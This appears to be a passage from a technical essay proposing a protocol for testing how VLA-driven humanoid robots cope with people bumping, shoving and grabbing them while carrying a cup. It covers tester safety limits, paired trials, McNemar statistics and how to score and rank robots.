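Motion-capture cameras could show who started the contact in most cases. The robot did if its surface was moving toward the person at first touch, and the person did if they reached for a robot arm that was still or moving away. Blame is harder to assign when a person thrusts a hand in front of a moving arm. It seems fair to blame the robot only if it could have detected the hand in time to stop.

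Neither rule covers whether the robot responded sensibly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of success and distance do not directly capture whether a robot waits or goes around a person when appropriate. A combined test has to define sensible responses separately.

### An illustration: carrying a cup to a table

The following protocol is an illustration. Nobody has run it, and a laboratory would have to adjust the numbers in pilot trials. It assumes a 35 kg humanoid with a VLA and a whole-body controller.

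The robot picks up an open plastic cup with 200 milliliters of cool water, carries it three meters and puts it on a marked spot on a table. It has 60 seconds, not counting time when someone is interfering. The task is complete if the cup stands on the spot with at least 180 milliliters left, which testers can check with a kitchen scale.

The robot first has to succeed in at least 12 of 20 undisturbed trials, because a push can't lower the success rate much if the robot already fails almost every time. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set this threshold in *RoboCasa-Shift*, a simulated study of how changes in lighting, camera angle, image sharpness and starting position affect a VLA. They screened 16 kitchen tasks with GR00T N1.5 and kept the four that passed. They left out SmolVLA and π0, which succeeded in 1 and 2 of 40 undisturbed trials.

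| Interference | Delivered by | Strength | Place | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | A person with a padded handle | 2 N·s in under 0.1 seconds | Upper arm | The fingers close on the cup |
| Shove | A ram, with nobody in reach | 5, 10 or 15 N·s | Front or back of the torso | One foot leaves the floor while the robot carries the cup |
| Grab | A person with a handle strapped to the robot | Up to 40 N for 1.5 seconds | Forearm of the arm holding the cup | The robot carries the cup or lowers it |
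| Taking the cup | A person | No force on the robot | The cup | The robot's hand is 10 centimeters away |

The moments follow the four stages Li and colleagues use to label their scenarios: approaching an object, making contact, moving it and placing it. Testing only one stage could be misleading, since one of their models recovered far more often when approaching an object than when placing it.

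According to the pendulum model, the three shoves would require steps of about 4, 8 and 11 centimeters. A robot may absorb the weakest with its feet in place, but it will probably have to step after the strongest. The protocol includes grabs as well as shoves because, as *A method to benchmark the balance resilience of robots* points out, people who interact with robots also push them repeatedly or for a long time.

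People can deliver repeatable pushes with the right tool. *Development and Evaluation of BenchBalance* describes a hand-held device for pushing people who wear an exoskeleton, a wearable robot that supports the body. After brief training, the experimenter could push consistently with it, but the trial had only one participant and did not include a humanoid robot.

A pad can only push, so for grabs the laboratory could strap a cuff to the robot's forearm and put a force sensor between the cuff and the tester's handle, much like the hooks that Yu and colleagues used to record forces. A glove with pressure sensors would imitate a real grab more closely and measure how the force spreads over the hand. But it would also put the tester's fingers near the robot's joints, so the laboratory should use it last.

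The tester cannot fully control the force, because a robot that gives way reduces it. The tester could therefore pull until a display shows 40 newtons or the handle has moved 20 centimeters, whichever comes first, and then hold on. A stiff robot would reach the force limit and a yielding one the distance limit, and both trials would count. If the laboratory instead discarded every pull that missed 40 newtons, it would lose the most trials from the robot that yields best.

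Every disturbed trial is paired with an undisturbed one that has the same cup position, water level, lighting and starting pose. A coin toss decides which runs first, because batteries drain and motors warm up. Except in the shove trials, the tester stands in the same place with the same equipment in both, so that the effect of the pull isn't mixed with the effect of having a person nearby, which was large in HARP-Bench.

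### The right response to each interference

As in the contact trials described earlier, the laboratory fixes the correct responses in advance and uses the same pull for every purpose.

| Situation | What the tester does | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Holds the forearm and says nothing | Yield or pause, keep the cup upright, and deliver it after release |
| Papers cover the marked spot | Pulls the forearm toward a clear part of the table | Put the cup on the clear part |
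| A child-sized dummy stands in the robot's way | Pulls the arm back and says "stop" | Stop, keep hold of the cup, and wait for permission |
| The cup is still on the counter | Takes it and puts it back somewhere else after five seconds | Wait, then pick it up from the new place |
| The cup is still on the counter | Takes it and leaves | Stop searching after 30 seconds and wait for instructions |

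HARP-Bench has no equivalent of the last case, because its avatar always returns the object. Two people who do not know which robot or software version they are watching should judge the responses from video.

### Protecting the tester

A machine delivers each pull 30 times, and a person takes over only if the robot has neither fallen nor exceeded a force limit. Throughout the trials, a slack tether connects the robot to an overhead rail, like the tether that protected Digit from the ram. This one must also keep the robot from landing on the tester. A second person holds the emergency stop.

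These rules decide when to stop:

- A trial ends if the force on the tester's hand reaches 70 newtons, half the clamp limit for a hand. The handle then releases by itself. The trial also ends if the robot steps over a line in front of the tester's feet or the tester calls a halt.
- Testing at a given strength ends after two falls in a row.
- All trials with people end after a fall toward the tester, a contact above the limits or a failure of the emergency stop. They resume only once the laboratory has found the cause and repeated the machine trials.

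RoboCup allows one handler to stand near an adult-size robot, but the trial fails if the handler touches the robot. The same rule should apply here, so that a trial doesn't count as a success when the handler prevented a fall.

The two-fall rule, which comes from the ram tests on Digit, can end testing early through bad luck. A robot that falls after 30% of pushes has about an even chance of falling twice in a row within ten pushes. The report should therefore list the remaining, stronger pushes as untested, not as failures.

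### Scoring a trial

The laboratory scores the task, falls, force and response separately. Four invented trials show how this works:

| What happens | Cup delivered? | Fall? | Peak force on the hand | Correct response? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent grab: the robot pauses, then continues | Yes | No | 38 N | Yes | Safe success |
| Silent grab: the robot walks on until the handle releases | Yes | No | 70 N | No | Unsafe, despite delivery |
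| Grab with a child in the way: the robot stops and waits | No | No | 40 N | Yes | Correct stop |
| Shove: the tether catches the robot | No | Yes | No person in reach | No | Fall |

A test that counted only deliveries would give the second robot full marks and the third none. Correct stops need a separate column because safe success requires a finished task, and the robot should not finish the task when stopping is correct.

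The record should also include the amount of water spilled and the stage at which the task failed. In RoboCasa-Shift, Wang and colleagues similarly divided each task into milestones and recorded the first one the robot did not reach. That milestone shows where progress stopped, but the cause may be earlier, as when a cup that slips during placement has been loose since the bump.

### Counting pairs

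RoboCasa-Shift has paired data that show how to analyze such trials. For the mildest change in starting position, Wang and colleagues moved the robot's base by a random amount, typically about 2 centimeters along each axis, and turned it by about 2 degrees. They tested 20 starting situations in each of four tasks, which gave 80 pairs. Both trials in a pair had the same scene, objects and random seed for the VLA. When they did not control the seed, the VLA produced different actions from the same start.

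| | Success after the move | Failure after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Success from the normal position | 45 | 14 |
| Failure from the normal position | 8 | 13 |

Successes fell from 59 to 53, a drop of 7.5 percentage points. But the outcome changed in 22 pairs, with 14 successes becoming failures and 8 failures becoming successes.

The appropriate test is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the move made no difference overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 is

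$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{22}{k}\frac{1}{2^{22}} \approx 0.29$$

A result like this would not be unusual if the move had no effect, so the data do not establish a drop. They do not rule one out either, since Wang and colleagues' 95% interval runs from a gain of 3.8 points to a loss of 18.8. The evidence becomes clear with larger moves, where changes split 19 to 7 at about 5 centimeters and 5 degrees ($p \approx 0.03$) and 24 to 3 at twice that ($p < 0.001$).

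Pairing makes the estimate more precise because some starting situations are hard with or without the disturbance. Two separate groups would need about 124 trials each to match the precision of these 80 pairs.

A small change at the start can alter the rest of an attempt, and some of the altered attempts happen to work, so the eight new successes don't show that moving the robot helps. On hardware, outcomes will sometimes differ even between two undisturbed trials, so a laboratory should also run pairs of undisturbed trials to measure how often this happens.

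Rinsing a sink accounted for five of the six successes lost overall, so the average is weak evidence about mild moves in general. McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, which is only roughly true when 20 of them share a task.

The cup protocol has nine conditions if each combination of strength and situation counts once. Running 30 pairs in each would take 540 trials, or 27 hours at three minutes per trial. With 30 pairs, the smallest drop that can reach the usual 5% threshold in McNemar's test is 20 points, which means six pairs change outcome, all in the same direction. Reliably detecting a drop of 7.5 points would take about 380 pairs if outcomes changed in either direction as often as in RoboCasa-Shift.

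### What zero failures can prove

The rule of $3/n$ for an event that never occurs in $n$ trials is an approximation. At 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on the event's true rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

In HARP-Bench's hardware study, the policy trained on interruptions succeeded in none of 30 interrupted trials, but its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Similarly, if people push a robot 300 times without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as 1% per push. At that rate, a robot that people push ten times a day would cause an injury every ten days on average.

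Showing that the risk of injury per push is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 injury-free pushes. No laboratory should attempt that with people, and the stopping rules would distort the result anyway because they are meant to end trials before anyone gets hurt. The laboratory should count every trial that these rules cut short.

Measured forces are much more informative than a count of injuries. Suppose testers push two robots 300 times each and nobody is hurt. On one, the force on the tester's hand never exceeds 30 newtons, while on the other it reaches 65 newtons six times. The second robot came close to the cutoff and needs more work before anyone tests it without a releasing handle.

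### Scripted people or improvising ones

Scripts make paired trials possible, but they also limit a test to interference its designers thought of. Someone who improvises can notice that the robot looks away from a cup as it turns, and take the cup at that moment.

A laboratory can improvise disturbances to find a robot's weaknesses, then use scripted ones to measure them. RoboRecover does this in simulation with its human-made scenarios. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if the replay put the robot's hand and the objects within 2 millimeters of their original positions. Nobody can repeat a hardware trial that exactly, but a tester can write down a disturbance that exposed a weakness and repeat it 30 times, pairing each trial with an undisturbed one.

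The failure rate should come only from those repeats, because an improviser who tries 50 things and reports the one that toppled the robot has found a real weakness but may also have been lucky. Improvising is also riskier for the tester, so it should start with moving the cup. For pushes, the improviser could choose the moment and let a machine deliver the force.

### One disturbance or several

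In a busy kitchen, someone may take the cup just as someone else bumps the robot. Testing each disturbance alone shows what to fix but may not predict what happens when they happen together.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) compared how six VLAs performed when six changes were applied one at a time and all together at the same strengths, using 400 matched starts in LIBERO. They changed the camera view, lighting, arm position, image quality, execution of movements and wording of the instruction, but did not test pushes.

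For OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, 13.5% of starts succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination at medium strength. Another 13.75% failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under the combination. These two groups almost cancelled out, so combining the changes appeared to make no difference to the overall rates, although the outcome differed for 27% of starts. For VLA-JEPA, another of the six, three quarters of the failures under the mildest combination came from starts that had succeeded under each change alone.

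Chance probably explains some of this. A VLA that succeeded in 97% of trials under all conditions would succeed in all of six separate trials only 83% of the time, and about 19% of starts would appear to change outcome. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the evaluation for the three VLAs that choose actions with some randomness, and the two rates changed by less than three percentage points. But chance alone would also produce similar rates each time. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of those three, so its result is stronger evidence.

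Testing six changes at once also can't show which of them interact. The cup test would be better with one or two pairs that people are likely to cause, such as a pull on the forearm while a sleeve covers the wrist camera. Guo and colleagues also used pairs, drawing one disturbance of the VLA's inputs and one of its outputs at random, and their trained model still beat π0 by 14.5 points. Only machines should apply combinations that include a shove until the robot has passed each part alone.

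### One score or several

A single score makes robots easy to rank, and buyers will probably invent one if testers don't, but the ranking can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose robot A delivers the cup in 27 of 30 trials and exceeds a force limit in two, while robot B delivers it in 21 and never exceeds a limit. If each delivery earns one point, A wins by 25 to 21 when a violation subtracts one point but loses by 21 to 7 when it subtracts ten.

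Equal drops in success rate can also come from different problems. In RoboCasa-Shift, a moderate camera tilt and a mild blur each lowered success by 18.8 points. Among the trials that went from success to failure, the robot missed its first milestone in 19% with the tilted camera and 36% with the blur. The blur made the robot fail early more often, so the two problems need different fixes.

A reasonable compromise is to set safety requirements that a robot must meet no matter how many deliveries it completes, then rank the robots that pass by their rate of safe success. The requirements are still a value judgment, but one that readers can see. The full results should appear next to the ranking because a hospital and a warehouse may want different limits.

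### Training for the test

Once buyers care about a test, companies will train their robots for it, and a high score may then reflect rehearsal, as in the Atlas video.

RoboRecover keeps its training and test scenarios separate, but this only partly solves the problem. Its LIBERO training scenarios come from 40 tasks and its test scenarios from 38. Since the standard LIBERO groups contain 40 tasks, the test tasks presumably all appear in training. The benchmark therefore measures recovery from new mistakes in familiar tasks. RobustVLA's training did not include external forces and helped only slightly against them, so skill at handling practiced disturbances may not carry over to others.

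For the cup test, the laboratory could publish the types of interference but keep the exact locations, strengths and timing secret. It could also keep one type entirely secret, such as hanging a shopping bag on the robot's arm, and report that result separately. The secret would not last long, because the robot's cameras record the test and its maker may keep the footage. The laboratory would therefore need a new hidden interference for each round, and a fixed public part to keep results comparable across years.
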